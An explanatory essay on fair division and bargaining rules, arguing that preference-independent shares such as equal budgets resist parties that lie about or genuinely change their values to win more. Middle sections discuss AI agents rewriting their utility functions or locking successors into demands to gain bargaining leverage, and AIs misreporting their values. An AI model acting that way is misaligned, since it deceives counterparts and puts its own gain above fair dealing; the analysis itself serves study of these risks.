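# Preference-independent shares as a defence against strategic changes of values

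## How can a party win a larger share by changing its values?

When several people, groups or value systems have a claim on the same resources, they need a rule for dividing them. Heirs split an estate, partners wind up a firm, and political philosophers ask how a society should distribute land or income among citizens who want different things from life. Many of the rules that economists study take the parties' preferences into account. Under some of these rules, preferences also determine how much each party gets, so a party can gain by changing what it wants. A preference-independent share is one whose size does not depend on anyone's preferences. Such shares have been proposed as a defence against parties that change their values for gain.

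Economists describe what a party wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the party likes better. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no change could help one party without hurting another, and envy-free if no party would prefer another's bundle to its own. Suppose A and B must split 100 identical units. A has no use for more than 20, while B could use all 100. An even split is envy-free, but it isn't Pareto efficient, because 30 of A's 50 units could go to B without hurting A. Giving B all 100 units is Pareto efficient, because giving any to A would hurt B, but then A envies B.

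### Wanting more and getting more

One rule for this case is to divide the units so that A and B are equally satisfied. A's satisfaction with x units is x/20, up to a maximum of 1, and B's satisfaction with the rest is (100 − x)/100. Setting the two equal gives A 16.7 units and B 83.3, which leaves each 83% satisfied.

Now suppose A comes to want 100 units, for the same sort of purpose as before. A and B then have the same utility function, so each gets 50. A is only half satisfied by its new standard, but by its old standard it has more than it could use, so its satisfaction rises from 83% to 100%. B's satisfaction falls from 83% to 50%.

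A didn't need to change its values nearly so much. If A comes to want s units, the rule gives it 100s/(s + 100), which reaches 20 when s is 25. Anything A takes beyond 20 units comes from B and doesn't serve A's original values.

| Units A wants | Units A gets | A's satisfaction, new standard | A's satisfaction, old standard | B's satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 99% | 5% | 99% |
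| 20 (no change) | 16.7 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 25 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Being hard to satisfy wins a party a larger share here because of the rule being used. Another rule rescales each party's utility so that the outcome without a deal (the disagreement point) counts as 0 and the party's best possible outcome counts as 1, then picks the allocation with the largest total. This gives the most weight to parties with little to gain, since rescaling magnifies small stakes. The forum post *Gains from trade* gives an extreme example, in which a creature that could go from one leaf to a galaxy's worth of leaves counts for almost nothing against a state with very little left to gain.

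Under that second rule, a party can gain by becoming easier to satisfy. Suppose two parties each want all 100 units and get nothing without a deal. Each unit is worth 1/100 to either party, so every split gives the same total. If A becomes content with 99 units, each of those units is worth 1/99 to A, slightly more than to B, and the largest total comes from giving A 99 units and B one. A is then 99% satisfied by its old standard. Because the values that win a larger share depend on the formula, there is no single set of greedy values to look out for.

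### Lying and really changing

Party A could also have got its 50 units by misreporting its preferences, that is, by stating false preferences while its real ones stayed the same. A value modification is a real change in what the party wants. The equal-satisfaction rule produces the same split in both cases, but they differ in what happens afterwards and in whether anyone can detect them.

If A lies, the original A still decides how to use the 50 units, whereas if A modifies its values, the new A decides. The modification does the old A no harm in the example, because the new A wants more of the same thing and its first 20 units go where the old A would have sent them. If A had come to want something else, the old A might have preferred the 16.7 units it would get without lying or changing its values. A lie that works is therefore at least as good for the party as the matching modification,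 but inspection can expose a lie. An inspector with perfect access to the modified A's mind would find that it sincerely wants 100 units.

Economists call a rule strategyproof if no party can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. With some care, their results about misreporting carry over to value modification. If a rule depends only on preferences, a party that modifies its values gets the same allocation as a liar who reports those values, so it can gain no more through the allocation than the liar could. A strategyproof rule therefore also prevents parties from gaining through the allocation by modifying their values.

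Lying well can take a lot of knowledge, because with many different goods the best lie (or the best new set of values) depends on what everyone else wants. In the comments on another forum post, *in the pareto world liars prosper*, one reader asked whether the liar has to know the other player's utility function, and recalled a talk on cake-cutting in which a liar who guessed it wrong risked ending up worse off. The reply was that the liar has to know both the utility function and the set of options. A needs none of this knowledge in the example with identical units, because claiming a bigger appetite never shrinks its share.

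### Why the old values are the yardstick

A party's success has to be measured by its original values, because otherwise any party could succeed by ceasing to want things. In the first line of the table, a party that trains itself to want only one unit ends up 99% satisfied by its new values, but with 5% of what it originally wanted.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out formally for artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. One design they study scores each future moment with the utility function the agent will have at that time. The best plan for that agent is to install a function that always returns the maximum. For example, a chess program could use a bug in its text interface to set its own utility permanently to 1. What they call a "realistic" agent foresees how a change would affect its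 later behaviour and scores the result with its current utility function. It would not use the bug, because a future self that gets maximum utility regardless of the result would play worse chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent, if it starts out choosing optimally, makes no modification that is worse by its original function.

That is the usual reason to expect an agent to guard its goals, but the proof assumes that what the agent receives from the world does not depend on its self-modifications. The paper calls this assumption reasonable if the agent's internals have some protection from outside. A division rule based on preferences breaks the assumption. A receives 50 units instead of 16.7 because its utility function changed. An agent that foresees this and judges the outcome by its present goals will make the change, for the same reason that it refused the others.

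### Shares that ignore preferences

The obvious defence is to give each party a preference-independent entitlement, which is a share whose size does not depend on anyone's preferences, neither the party's own nor its rivals'. The contents of the share may still depend on preferences. Two heirs might each have a right to half of an estate by value, while their preferences determine who takes the house and who takes the boat. With 100 identical units the contents hardly matter, and an entitlement of 50 for A remains 50 whether A wants 20 units or 100. When the resources differ in kind, "size" needs a definition, and designs for such shares differ mainly in how they define it.

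Equal budgets are the design that economists have studied most. Each party gets the same amount of artificial money, which it can spend only on the resources on offer. An auctioneer or a computer looks for prices at which everything sells exactly once when each party buys the bundle it likes best among those it can afford. Economists call the outcome competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI), though "equal-budget equilibrium" is a plainer name. In this design, the size of a party's share means its budget.

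A baseline date ties shares to the facts on a past day. For instance, the parties to an agreement might take shares in proportion to their membership ten years before they signed it. A party's share does not change if it has since grown, shrunk or converted to a new creed.

An equal split gives every party the same number of fungible claims, which are interchangeable like shares of one class of a company's stock. Each claim might be a right to a millionth of everything in the pool, and the size of a party's share is then the number of claims it holds.

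### Artificial agents that rewrite themselves

People change their values slowly and have trouble proving that they have done so. A computer program may be able to do both quickly, so much of the discussion of strategic value modification concerns AI systems. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) starts from the usual view that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to reason across every field, would keep its goals intact. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would judge a switch to thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, so it would normally keep its old goal.

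The machine would change its utility function, they argue, if it expected to do better by its old one after the change. This is likely only if the machine cares how other agents treat it and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. Changing its behaviour while keeping its goals may not be enough, they add, because others may respond to the goals themselves. A villain with a gun and a brain scanner who demands a change of values, for example, will not accept a change in behaviour alone. A division rule that takes preferences as an input also responds to a party's values, and can reward a change in them with extra units.

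In their negotiating example, two agents must split $100 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If one agent's utility function makes any share below 80% a disaster, the other will probably let it have $80. The second agent gives way because refusing would leave it with nothing, whereas in the equal-satisfaction example a formula responds to A's wants. The negotiating example is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of how often such a change would work. Miller and colleagues say we should have "great uncertainty" about how an AGI would modify itself to gain a negotiating advantage, since nobody knows which negotiations it would face.

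They also see reasons the tactic could backfire. An agent would do even better by only pretending to change, so others will look for evidence that is hard to fake, and may suspect a hidden program that later restores the old goals. Repeated changes also endanger the agent itself. In one of their stories, a paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and each adopts half of the other's goal. A stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them both with war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up opposed to paperclips. Each step looked good by the values it held just before, but the outcome could hardly be worse by the values it started with. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should make itself refuse any later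 change that would be a loss by its first utility function.

In forum discussions of bargaining theory for AIs, the worry began with parties lying about their values. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argued that, given a few further assumptions, liars can exploit any bargaining rule with Pareto efficient outcomes in some situations, even if the disagreement point is set from outside, independently of the parties' preferences. The post *Lying in negotiations* describes a trade-off in which a rule that allows more gains from trade also gives liars more to exploit. One remedy it considers is to inspect the opponent's code and history to find out what it really values.

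Inspecting an opponent's present mind would not be enough to guard against strategic changes of values, because its history would have to be visible too. This point emerged in an informal exchange in the comments on Udell (2022), *Abadarian Trades*. *Abadarian Trades* proposes that a party always accept fair offers and accept unfair ones only sometimes, rarely enough that the other side never gains by making them. If $10 each is fair and the other side offers $4 while keeping $15, the party accepts with a probability just under two thirds, so the other side can expect slightly less than $10. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether an opponent could get round this by choosing a utility function that makes a lopsided deal look acceptable. He was thinking mainly of AIs that can read each other's minds. Tom Shlomi replied that mind-reading does not solve the problem of agents that modify themselves, or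 build successors with different goals, before the bargaining starts. One would have to bargain with such an agent as though it still had its original utility function. Kokotajlo answered that the AIs he had in mind could read each other's whole history, including their predecessors.

An agent can change a successor's goals for reasons other than winning a larger share. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, studies "surrogate goals", where an agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about some new goal than about the agent's own. The aim is to draw threats towards the new goal without changing how much the successor concedes. The group's research agenda also describes a more dangerous use of successors. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and if each needs time to verify what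 the other has done, both could be committed before either finds out.

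## What happens when every party picks its values to win the bargain?

In the examples so far, only A changed its values. B can change its own too, and then what each party wins depends on what the other has done. Economists have studied this as a game in which every party states a utility function, true or false, and a bargaining rule turns the statements into a division. Many of their results concern a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, and in several of them the parties end up with equal budgets.

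### Nash's rule

Nash described a bargain by the utilities that each possible agreement would give the parties, together with the disagreement point. His rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that this is the only rule that is Pareto efficient, treats parties in identical positions alike, gives a result that doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility, and keeps the same choice when some other agreement becomes unavailable.

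Since units don't matter, a party can't win more by caring twice as much about everything, but the shape of its utility function does affect the outcome. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country that wants to join the European Union negotiates the tariff it will charge on the Union's goods. If each side's utility is linear in the rate, the Nash bargaining solution is a tariff of 50%, and doubling the Union's utility doesn't change that. But if the country's utility is the square root of the rate, the tariff falls to 33%.

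To see how much, let A and B divide one unit of a good, with nothing for either if they fail to agree. A gets x and has utility x^a, while B gets 1 − x and has utility (1 − x)^b. The rule maximises x^a(1 − x)^b, or equivalently its logarithm, a ln x + b ln(1 − x). At the maximum the derivative is zero, so a/x = b/(1 − x), which gives

x = a/(a + b).

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, A gets a third of the good. If A changes its exponent to 1, it gets half. Judged by A's original values, this raises A's satisfaction from 58% to 71% of what the whole good would give it. B's satisfaction falls from 67% to 50%.

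The exponent measures a party's attitude to risk. When a is 0.5, A is risk-averse and values a quarter of the good for certain as much as a coin toss for all of it. A party with an exponent of 1 is risk-neutral and cares only about its average share, and one with an exponent above 1 is risk-loving. Risk aversion reduces A's share because A's utility responds weakly to changes in that share. At an equal split, moving 1% of A's units to B lowers A's utility by only about 0.5% and raises B's by 1%, so the product of their utilities grows. Further transfers keep raising the product until A's share falls to a third.

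Nash's rule does not reward every change that the equal-satisfaction rule rewards. In the opening example, A had no use for more than 20 of the 100 units. Nash's rule would give A all 20, so A would gain nothing by wanting more.

### One good and two cautious parties

A larger a gives A a larger share whatever B's exponent is, and the same holds for B. If neither exponent can exceed 1, both parties will choose 1 and split the good equally. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved this for the case where each party may state any concave utility function, the kind that risk-averse or risk-neutral parties have. When two parties divide a single good by Nash's rule, stating the straight-line function is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the other party does, and the result is equal division.

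*Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) covers several goods and assumes that everyone already knows how each party ranks the possible bundles. A party can therefore misstate only how concave its utility function is, and its dominant strategy is to state the least concave function that fits its known ranking. This leads to equal division only when there is one good.

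In this contest the more cautious party has more room to change its values. A's share rose from a third to a half, while B was already risk-neutral and could not respond. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) describes the outcome as biased in favour of the party that was able to lie. If both parties start with an exponent of 0.5, both change their values, but the split is equal either way.

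A party that really changes also keeps its new attitude to risk after the bargain. Once the risk-neutral A had won its half, it would stake all of it on a double-or-nothing bet at slightly better than even odds. By its original values, that bet is worth about 50% of full satisfaction, less than the 58% it had before it changed. A party that only claimed to be risk-neutral would turn the bet down.

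### Several goods and private tastes

When there are several goods and no party knows the others' tastes, a party can also lie about which goods it prefers. No claim is then best in all circumstances, so economists look for Nash equilibria, which are sets of claims where no party can gain by changing only its own claim.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed two parties who divide any number of goods. Each states a concave, increasing utility function along with a way to break ties, and the rule may be Nash's or any of a class that includes the equal-satisfaction rule. He proved that every equal-budget equilibrium for the parties' true utilities is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the game. (Strictly, these are "constrained" equilibria, in which nobody may ask for more of a good than exists.)

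Suppose A and B divide 100 units of land and 100 of water. A's true utility from L units of land and W of water is L^0.75 × W^0.25, and B's is L^0.25 × W^0.75. With equal budgets, land and water have the same price and each party can afford 100 units in total. A buys 75 of land and 25 of water, and B buys 25 of land and 75 of water.

Nash's rule produces the same division if both parties falsely claim to be risk-neutral and to find land and water perfectly interchangeable. Every split that gives each of them 100 units in total is equally good by their stated utilities, and they break the tie by both proposing the split described above. A can't do better by making a different claim. Nash's rule always gives a party at least half of the stated utility it would get from having everything, so B, given its claim, will receive at least 100 units. That leaves A with at most 100, and the 100 units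 A likes best are 75 of land and 25 of water. The same reasoning applies to B.

Honest claims would give A a worse outcome if its true utility were the square root of the function above. A would then rank bundles in the same order but be more averse to risk, and it would get only 60 units of land and 14 of water.

Sobel's 1981 theorem shows that equal-budget equilibria are among the outcomes, but there may be others. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, reports that the outcomes are exactly the equal-budget equilibria if one counts only equilibria of the bargaining game in which both parties claim linear utilities, meaning a fixed value per unit of each good. Parties may also claim nonlinear utilities, though, and Gómez notes that Sobel gave a "non-pathological example" of an equilibrium with such claims.

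### More parties and other rules

The opening section's rule of adding up rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it in *Relative Utilitarianism* from weakened versions of the axioms Kenneth Arrow used in his work on voting. In *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, Sobel (2001) let any number of parties state concave, increasing functions under this rule. He found again that every constrained equal-budget equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium outcome. He also gave conditions under which these are the only Nash equilibrium outcomes, as long as no party picks its claim at random.

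In the single-good case, where both parties wanted all 100 units, A won 99 by becoming content with 99. B can reply by becoming content with 98, which gives it 98 and leaves A with two. They can keep undercutting each other until they reach 50. Neither gains by going lower, because a party that is content with 40 units is sure of only 40. The parties compete to be more easily satisfied under this rule and less cautious under Nash's, but under both they end up with 50 units each.

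In Kıbrıs's 2002 paper, each party has an endowment, which it keeps if there is no deal. The bargaining rule can be any that is Pareto efficient and never leaves a party worse off, by its stated utility, than its endowment would. Under any such rule, and for any number of parties, every constrained market equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium outcome in which all parties claim the same linear utility, with the market prices as its weights. With two parties, every equilibrium in linear claims is also a market equilibrium. To extend this second result to more than two parties, Kıbrıs also needs to assume that everyone prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks one.

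A party's budget in this model is the market value of its endowment. A party that starts with 70% of every good has 70% of the total budget, and budgets are equal only if the endowments are worth the same.

### Is it as good to start from equal budgets?

These theorems suggest that if parties end up with equal budgets after manipulating a bargaining rule, one could simply give them equal budgets at the start. The argument is strong for two risk-averse parties and a single good, because each party has one best strategy and there is only one outcome. Giving each party half from the start produces the same division without either having to change its values.

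The equality, however, comes from the rules rather than the contest. Kıbrıs's survey describes weighted versions of Nash's rule, in which the exponents on the gains represent bargaining power. If A's weight is 0.7 and B's is 0.3, two risk-neutral parties split a single good 70 to 30. Unequal endowments likewise lead to unequal final shares. Manipulation removes the advantage of having been less cautious from the start, leaving each party with the position the rule or the endowments gave it. This is a reason to expect shares that don't depend on attitudes to risk, but it doesn't favour equal shares over, say, shares in proportion to past membership.

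With several goods, the shortcut is even weaker. The claims that support an equal-budget equilibrium use its prices, which depend on everyone's true tastes. The theorems don't show how parties who hide their tastes would find those prices. The parties must also coordinate on how to break ties. Kıbrıs also gives a case where two parties both understate the worth of a good they would share, and neither gains by raising its claim alone. They produce none of the good, although they could do better by producing some. The further assumption about bundles rules this case out.

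The theorems also treat a party's choice of values as a misreport, which matters when there are several goods. Suppose A really does come to find land and water interchangeable. It then has no reason to propose 75 units of land and 25 of water, because any other 100 units would please it as much. If the tie-break gave it 100 units of water and no land, it would be content, but that share would be worthless by its original values. A party that only lied would still have its old tastes when breaking the tie, whereas one that changed its values would have to keep a trace of its taste for land, strong enough to settle ties but too weak to change anything else.

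Equal budgets would not end misreporting either. With several goods, a party can still misstate its tastes to lower the prices of what it wants.

### Values that like risk

All these results limit the parties to concave utilities. Kıbrıs interprets this as the parties "being known to be risk-averse", and an arbitrator could enforce this limit by refusing any other claim. Gómez objects that, without an arbitrator, a party willing to lie about its utility has no reason to claim only risk-averse ones. The objection is stronger for a party that really changes its values, since it can become risk-seeking and report this truthfully.

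If the formula a/(a + b) still applied above 1, there would be no limit to what a party could win. Against an A with an exponent of 0.5, B would get 90% of the good with an exponent of 4.5, and more with a larger one. But Nash's model also lets the parties agree on lotteries, and a risk-loving party will often prefer one. With lotteries, the Nash bargaining solution against the same A looks like this:

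| B's exponent | What B gets | B's average share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no change) | 67% for certain | 67% |
| 1.5 | 75% for certain | 75% |
| 2 | 89% with probability 0.75, otherwise nothing | 67% |
| 3 | 96% with probability 0.625, otherwise nothing | 60% |

A coin toss for the whole good is now always available, and it would give A half of its maximum utility. Nash's rule never gives A less than that. A quarter of the good is worth exactly half to A, so B can't get more than three quarters for certain. The best choice in the table by B's original, risk-neutral values is 1.5. If B goes beyond that, the deal becomes a gamble that gives B a smaller share on average.

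So B now gains by adopting a convex utility function, whereas a linear one was its best choice when only concave utilities were allowed. A gains nothing by becoming risk-neutral in reply, because the solution would then be a coin toss for the whole good, which by A's original values is worth the same as the quarter it already had.

Gómez analysed a similar game, in which the parties may state any increasing utility function that fits their known ranking of bundles. If their stated utilities are so risk-loving that the set of possible results is no longer convex (roughly, if a lottery could beat some of the sure agreements), a coin toss decides who gets everything. He found that under these rules any efficient division can be an equilibrium outcome, provided that both parties like it at least as much as the coin toss. His two-good example reduces to a division between A, with an exponent of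 0.5, and B, with an exponent of 1. A gets a third if both are honest and a half if they may state only concave functions. Without that limit, A can get anything from a quarter to a half, so equal division is only the best of the possible outcomes for A.

In other equilibria, both parties claim to need so much that the coin toss decides. This can be wasteful, because A and B would each get half of their maximum utility from the toss, whereas a split of 37.5% to 62.5% would give them 61% and 62.5%.

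Because there are so many equilibria, it matters who commits first. If B can commit itself to an exponent of about 2.4, it values three quarters of the good the same as a coin toss for the whole, and Nash's rule won't give it less. A must then choose between a quarter and the coin toss, which it values equally. B can therefore push for nearly three quarters, compared with the two thirds it would get if both were honest. A party that lies about its values has to convince the other side that it will stick to its claim, whereas one that has really changed its values is already committed. But it also has to live with the new values. The changed B would give up a sure three quarters for barely better than even odds of getting everything, which is a bad trade by its original values.

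When an agreement can involve a lottery, a party may gain by becoming more risk-averse rather than less. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, confirm that risk aversion is a disadvantage when the parties bargain over sure things. But when an agreement might leave a party worse off than no agreement, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept, and Nash's rule gives it those terms.

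For example, suppose A and B can either keep a safe 25 units each or pool their efforts for an indivisible prize worth 100 units. They can negotiate only the probability that A gets the prize, and the loser gets nothing. If both are risk-neutral, the Nash bargaining solution is 50%. If A's utility is the square root of its units, the safe 25 is worth half as much to A as the prize, and the solution gives A a probability of 62.5%. A risk-neutral A would therefore raise its expected winnings from 50 units to 62.5 by becoming risk-averse. If it became even more risk-averse, its probability of winning could approach 75%, where B's expected winnings would be no more than the 25 units it could have kept.

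## How do equal budgets let values decide what a party gets but not how much?

In an equal-budget equilibrium, every party starts with the same budget and can't get a larger one by changing its preferences. Preferences determine how each party spends its budget, and that spending determines prices. Parties that manipulate a bargaining rule often reach such an equilibrium, and an auctioneer can also aim for it directly.

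### Finding the prices

Suppose A and B inherit an orchard, a meadow and a lake, which they can divide up or use in turns. Each spreads 100 points over the three, much as visitors to the fair-division website Spliddit do. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) explain in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities* that such sites use points because ranking every combination of objects is complex with six objects and impossible with ten or more. Points are simpler because the utilities are additive, meaning that a party's utility is the sum of the points for what it gets, and half the meadow is worth half the meadow's points.

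| | Orchard | Meadow | Lake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's points | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| B's points | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Final price in tokens | 80 | 40 | 80 |

The auctioneer gives each party 100 tokens and tries a set of prices. If each item costs about 67 tokens, A gets 0.9 points per token from the orchard and much less from the others, so it asks for one and a half orchards. B asks for one and a half lakes, and nobody asks for the meadow. The auctioneer therefore raises the prices of the orchard and the lake and lowers the price of the meadow.

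When the orchard costs 80 tokens, the meadow 40 and the lake 80, A gets 0.75 points per token from either the orchard or the meadow, but only 0.125 from the lake. A spends 80 tokens on the orchard and 20 on half the meadow. B buys the lake and the other half of the meadow. Each party values its share at 75 points, compared with 50 for half of everything.

A division and a set of prices form an equal-budget equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

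- Each party's bundle is the one it likes best among all the bundles that cost no more than the common budget.
- The bundles together use up exactly what there is.

The result is envy-free because the budgets are equal. A could have bought B's bundle with its 100 tokens but preferred its own. Either party could also have bought half of everything, so neither does worse than it would from an even split.

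The division is also Pareto efficient, as long as each party always has a use for more of something. If another division were better for A and no worse for B, A's new bundle would have to cost more than 100 tokens, or A would have bought it already. B's would have to cost at least 100, or B could have bought it and had tokens left for something more. Together the bundles would cost more than 200 tokens, the price of the whole estate, so no such division is possible.

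Multiplying a party's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change its preferences or its budget. If A gave the orchard 60,000 points, the meadow 30,000 and the lake 10,000, it would still prefer the same bundle at the same prices and still have 100 tokens.

### The Eisenberg–Gale program

With additive utilities, the auctioneer doesn't need to search for prices by trial and error. Let u_ia be the points that party i gives to good a, let z_ia be the fraction of a that it gets, and let U_i be its total, the sum of u_ia × z_ia over all goods. The program that Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959 is:

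maximise Σ_i ln U_i, subject to Σ_i z_ia ≤ 1 for every good a, with no z_ia below zero.

This program is Nash's rule written in logarithms, with a disagreement point at which everyone has nothing. Its solution implies equal budgets, even though the program doesn't mention budgets or prices.

Giving party i a little more of good a raises ln U_i at the rate u_ia/U_i. At the maximum, everyone who gets some of a must have the same rate, and nobody else can have a higher one, because otherwise moving some of a would raise the total. Call this highest rate p_a and treat it as the price of a. Party i then spends

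Σ_a p_a z_ia = Σ_a (u_ia/U_i) z_ia = U_i/U_i = 1.

Every party spends its whole budget of 1. In the estate, A's rate for the orchard is 60/75, or 0.8, which is a price of 80 tokens if each budget is 100 tokens.

The cancellation in the last step requires that doubling a party's bundle doubles its utility. Economists call preferences homothetic if some utility function with this property represents them, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin note that the equivalence holds for all such preferences. If preferences are not homothetic, an equal-budget equilibrium still exists as long as they are convex, which roughly means that parties like mixtures at least as much as extremes. But there may be several equilibria that favour different parties, and solving the program no longer finds them.

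In budget terms, Nash's rule gives a more risk-averse party a smaller budget. If A's utility is the square root of a function that doubles when the bundle doubles, then ln U_A is half the log of that function, and A spends only 0.5 while B spends 1. The equal-budget rule uses only A's ranking of bundles, so A's attitude to risk doesn't affect its budget.

Chores are harder to divide this way than goods. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) show in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of chores and people. Any method of picking one will sometimes produce a very different division after a tiny change in someone's points. They consider the equal-satisfaction rule more practical for chores.

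### Wanting what you won't get

In the estate, A gives the lake 10 points and gets none of it. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call this a lost bid. They prove that, under equal budgets, the division stays the same when a party changes its bid on a good it gets none of both before and after the change. They call this property independence of lost bids.

Under the conditions above, A's bid on the lake matters only through the requirement that A's rate for the lake, 10/75, be no higher than the lake's price of 0.8. If A raises its bid from 10 points to 30, the rate becomes 30/75, or 0.4, and the requirement still holds. A's total of 75 comes from the orchard and the meadow, so it doesn't change. A could come to want the lake almost as much as the orchard without changing how the land is divided.

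Under the equal-satisfaction rule, A gains from the same change. When A gives the lake 30 points, everything together is worth 120 points to A, so the 75 points it gets are only 62.5% of the total. To equalise satisfaction, the rule raises A's share of the meadow from a half to 73%, in effect compensating A for a lake it was never going to get. By its original values, A's satisfaction rises from 75% to 82%, while B's falls from 75% to 68%.

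Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that under the equal-satisfaction rule, a party always gains by inflating its losing bids, as long as they still lose, and that this hurts every other party. The inflation is also hard to detect, because an observer has little evidence of how much a party would enjoy something it never receives.

With n parties and p goods, an efficient division almost always contains at least (n − 1)(p − 1) lost bids, which is 171 of the 200 bids when ten parties divide 20 goods. According to Bogomolnaia and Moulin, the equal-budget rule is the only one that is unaffected by changes to lost bids that stay lost, is efficient, treats all parties and goods alike, and meets two mild consistency conditions.

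Winning bids do affect the division. If a party raises its bid on one good and leaves its other bids unchanged, its share of that good never shrinks under equal budgets, but it can under the equal-satisfaction rule. In one of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's examples, a party that likes one good twice as much as another gets 86% of the better one under the equal-satisfaction rule, and 80% if it likes that good three times as much. Under equal budgets it gets the whole good in both cases.

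A party can still gain by lying, through a price effect. A could win more of the meadow by understating how much it values the orchard, but to do this it must know something about B's bids. Bogomolnaia and colleagues point out that whether overstating or understating a value is profitable depends on the whole problem, whereas under the equal-satisfaction rule the profitable lie is always to raise losing bids and lower winning ones.

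### Dworkin's auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *What is Equality?* (1981), arrived at equal budgets by thinking about justice. He considered a man deciding how to divide his wealth among his children. If he wants them to have equal welfare, he has to decide whether a child's expensive tastes count in the same way as a handicap. If he wants them to have equal resources, and they are already about equally rich, he may simply divide the money equally.

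An equal division is less obvious when the resources are of different kinds. Dworkin imagined people shipwrecked on a desert island, each with the same number of clamshells, who bid for everything on the island. The auction continues until everything sells and nobody wants to run it again. The outcome passes what he called the envy test, because anyone who preferred someone else's bundle would have bid for it. Lecture notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019) note how unusual this argument is. If Dworkin is right, defining an equal share requires a market, even though markets are usually seen as a source of inequality.

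Giving everyone an identical slice of every resource would also pass the envy test, so the argument needs a measure of what a share is worth, which the auction provides. On this view, a share's value is its opportunity cost, which Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* describe as the cost of denying the things in it to other people. That value doesn't depend on how much pleasure the owner takes in the share. Things that everyone wants are expensive, so a castaway with unusual tastes gets more for the same clamshells.

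Equal shares in this sense can leave parties far from equally satisfied. In another example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, three parties each like only one of three goods, and a fourth likes all three equally. With a budget of 1 each, every good costs 4/3. Each single-minded party buys three quarters of its favourite, and the flexible party gets a quarter of everything, which is no better than an even split. Bogomolnaia and Moulin accept the objection that the rule doesn't reward flexibility, but they think the equal-satisfaction rule gives the flexible party too much, since it would get half of everything.

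The flexible party would be worse off by its old values if it became single-minded. If it came to want only the first good, it would compete with one rival for that good and get half of it. By its old values it would then have half a good instead of three quarters of one, although by its new values it would be 50% satisfied instead of 25%.

However, prices don't match opportunity cost exactly. At the final prices in the estate example, B would give up at most 13 tokens for the orchard, but A pays 80. The meadow costs 40, which is what either party would pay. A pays so much for the orchard because its tokens have no other use, and at a lower price it would have more left to bid for the meadow. So a price measures what others give up only when others are close to buying. A exploits the gap between 13 and 80 when it understates how much it values the orchard.

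*Reformulating Equality of Resources* argues that economists have misinterpreted Dworkin's criterion, largely because he was imprecise, and that it needs a clearer account of which preferences the envy test should use. This matters if preferences can change, because a party might envy another's bundle by its old values but not by its new ones.

### Parties that need more or benefit more

Equal budgets ignore how much good a share does its owner. Dworkin's answer for handicaps was insurance, which the castaways could buy with their clamshells before knowing who would need it. Insurance addresses bad luck, but not the case of a party that would get far more out of every unit than anyone else.

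In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that such parties may one day exist. They discuss conscious computer programs that could have superhumanly strong claims to resources, partly because large numbers of them could gain a great deal from small amounts. The forum page *Super-beneficiaries* uses that term for beings that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency.

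Suppose a person gets one unit of well-being from each of 100 identical items, and a digital mind gets 1,000. With equal budgets, each receives 50 items, and total well-being is 50,050. If the mind received everything, the total would be 100,000. Equal budgets produce the same split however much more the mind gains from each item, because multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the allocation.

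One reply is that trade will move resources to those who want them most. This works well for parties that are quickly satisfied. In the opening example, A can use only 20 of the 100 units. If each party has a budget of 100 tokens, the price is 1.25 tokens per unit, so A buys its 20 units for 25 tokens and B spends its whole budget on the other 80. The outcome is efficient and envy-free, and A has no reason to change its values because it already has all it can use.

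Trade also helps parties that want different things, as in the estate, where both got 75 points instead of 50. If the digital mind wanted electricity and the person wanted land, each could get most of what it cared about. But trade responds only to how strongly a party wants one thing relative to the other things it wants. When the person and the mind want the same units, they have nothing to exchange, and the mind gets no extra units even though it would benefit a thousand times as much from them.

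A designer could change the budgets instead. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* studies a market with two groups of people and raises the budget of the group with the lower average utility until the averages match. A simple search finds the right budget, and nobody envies anyone else in their own group.

For the person and the mind, this adjustment would move resources in the opposite direction from the one that maximises well-being. Equal well-being means giving the person 99.9 units and the mind 0.1. The objections that equal budgets ignore need and that they ignore intensity therefore call for opposite corrections.

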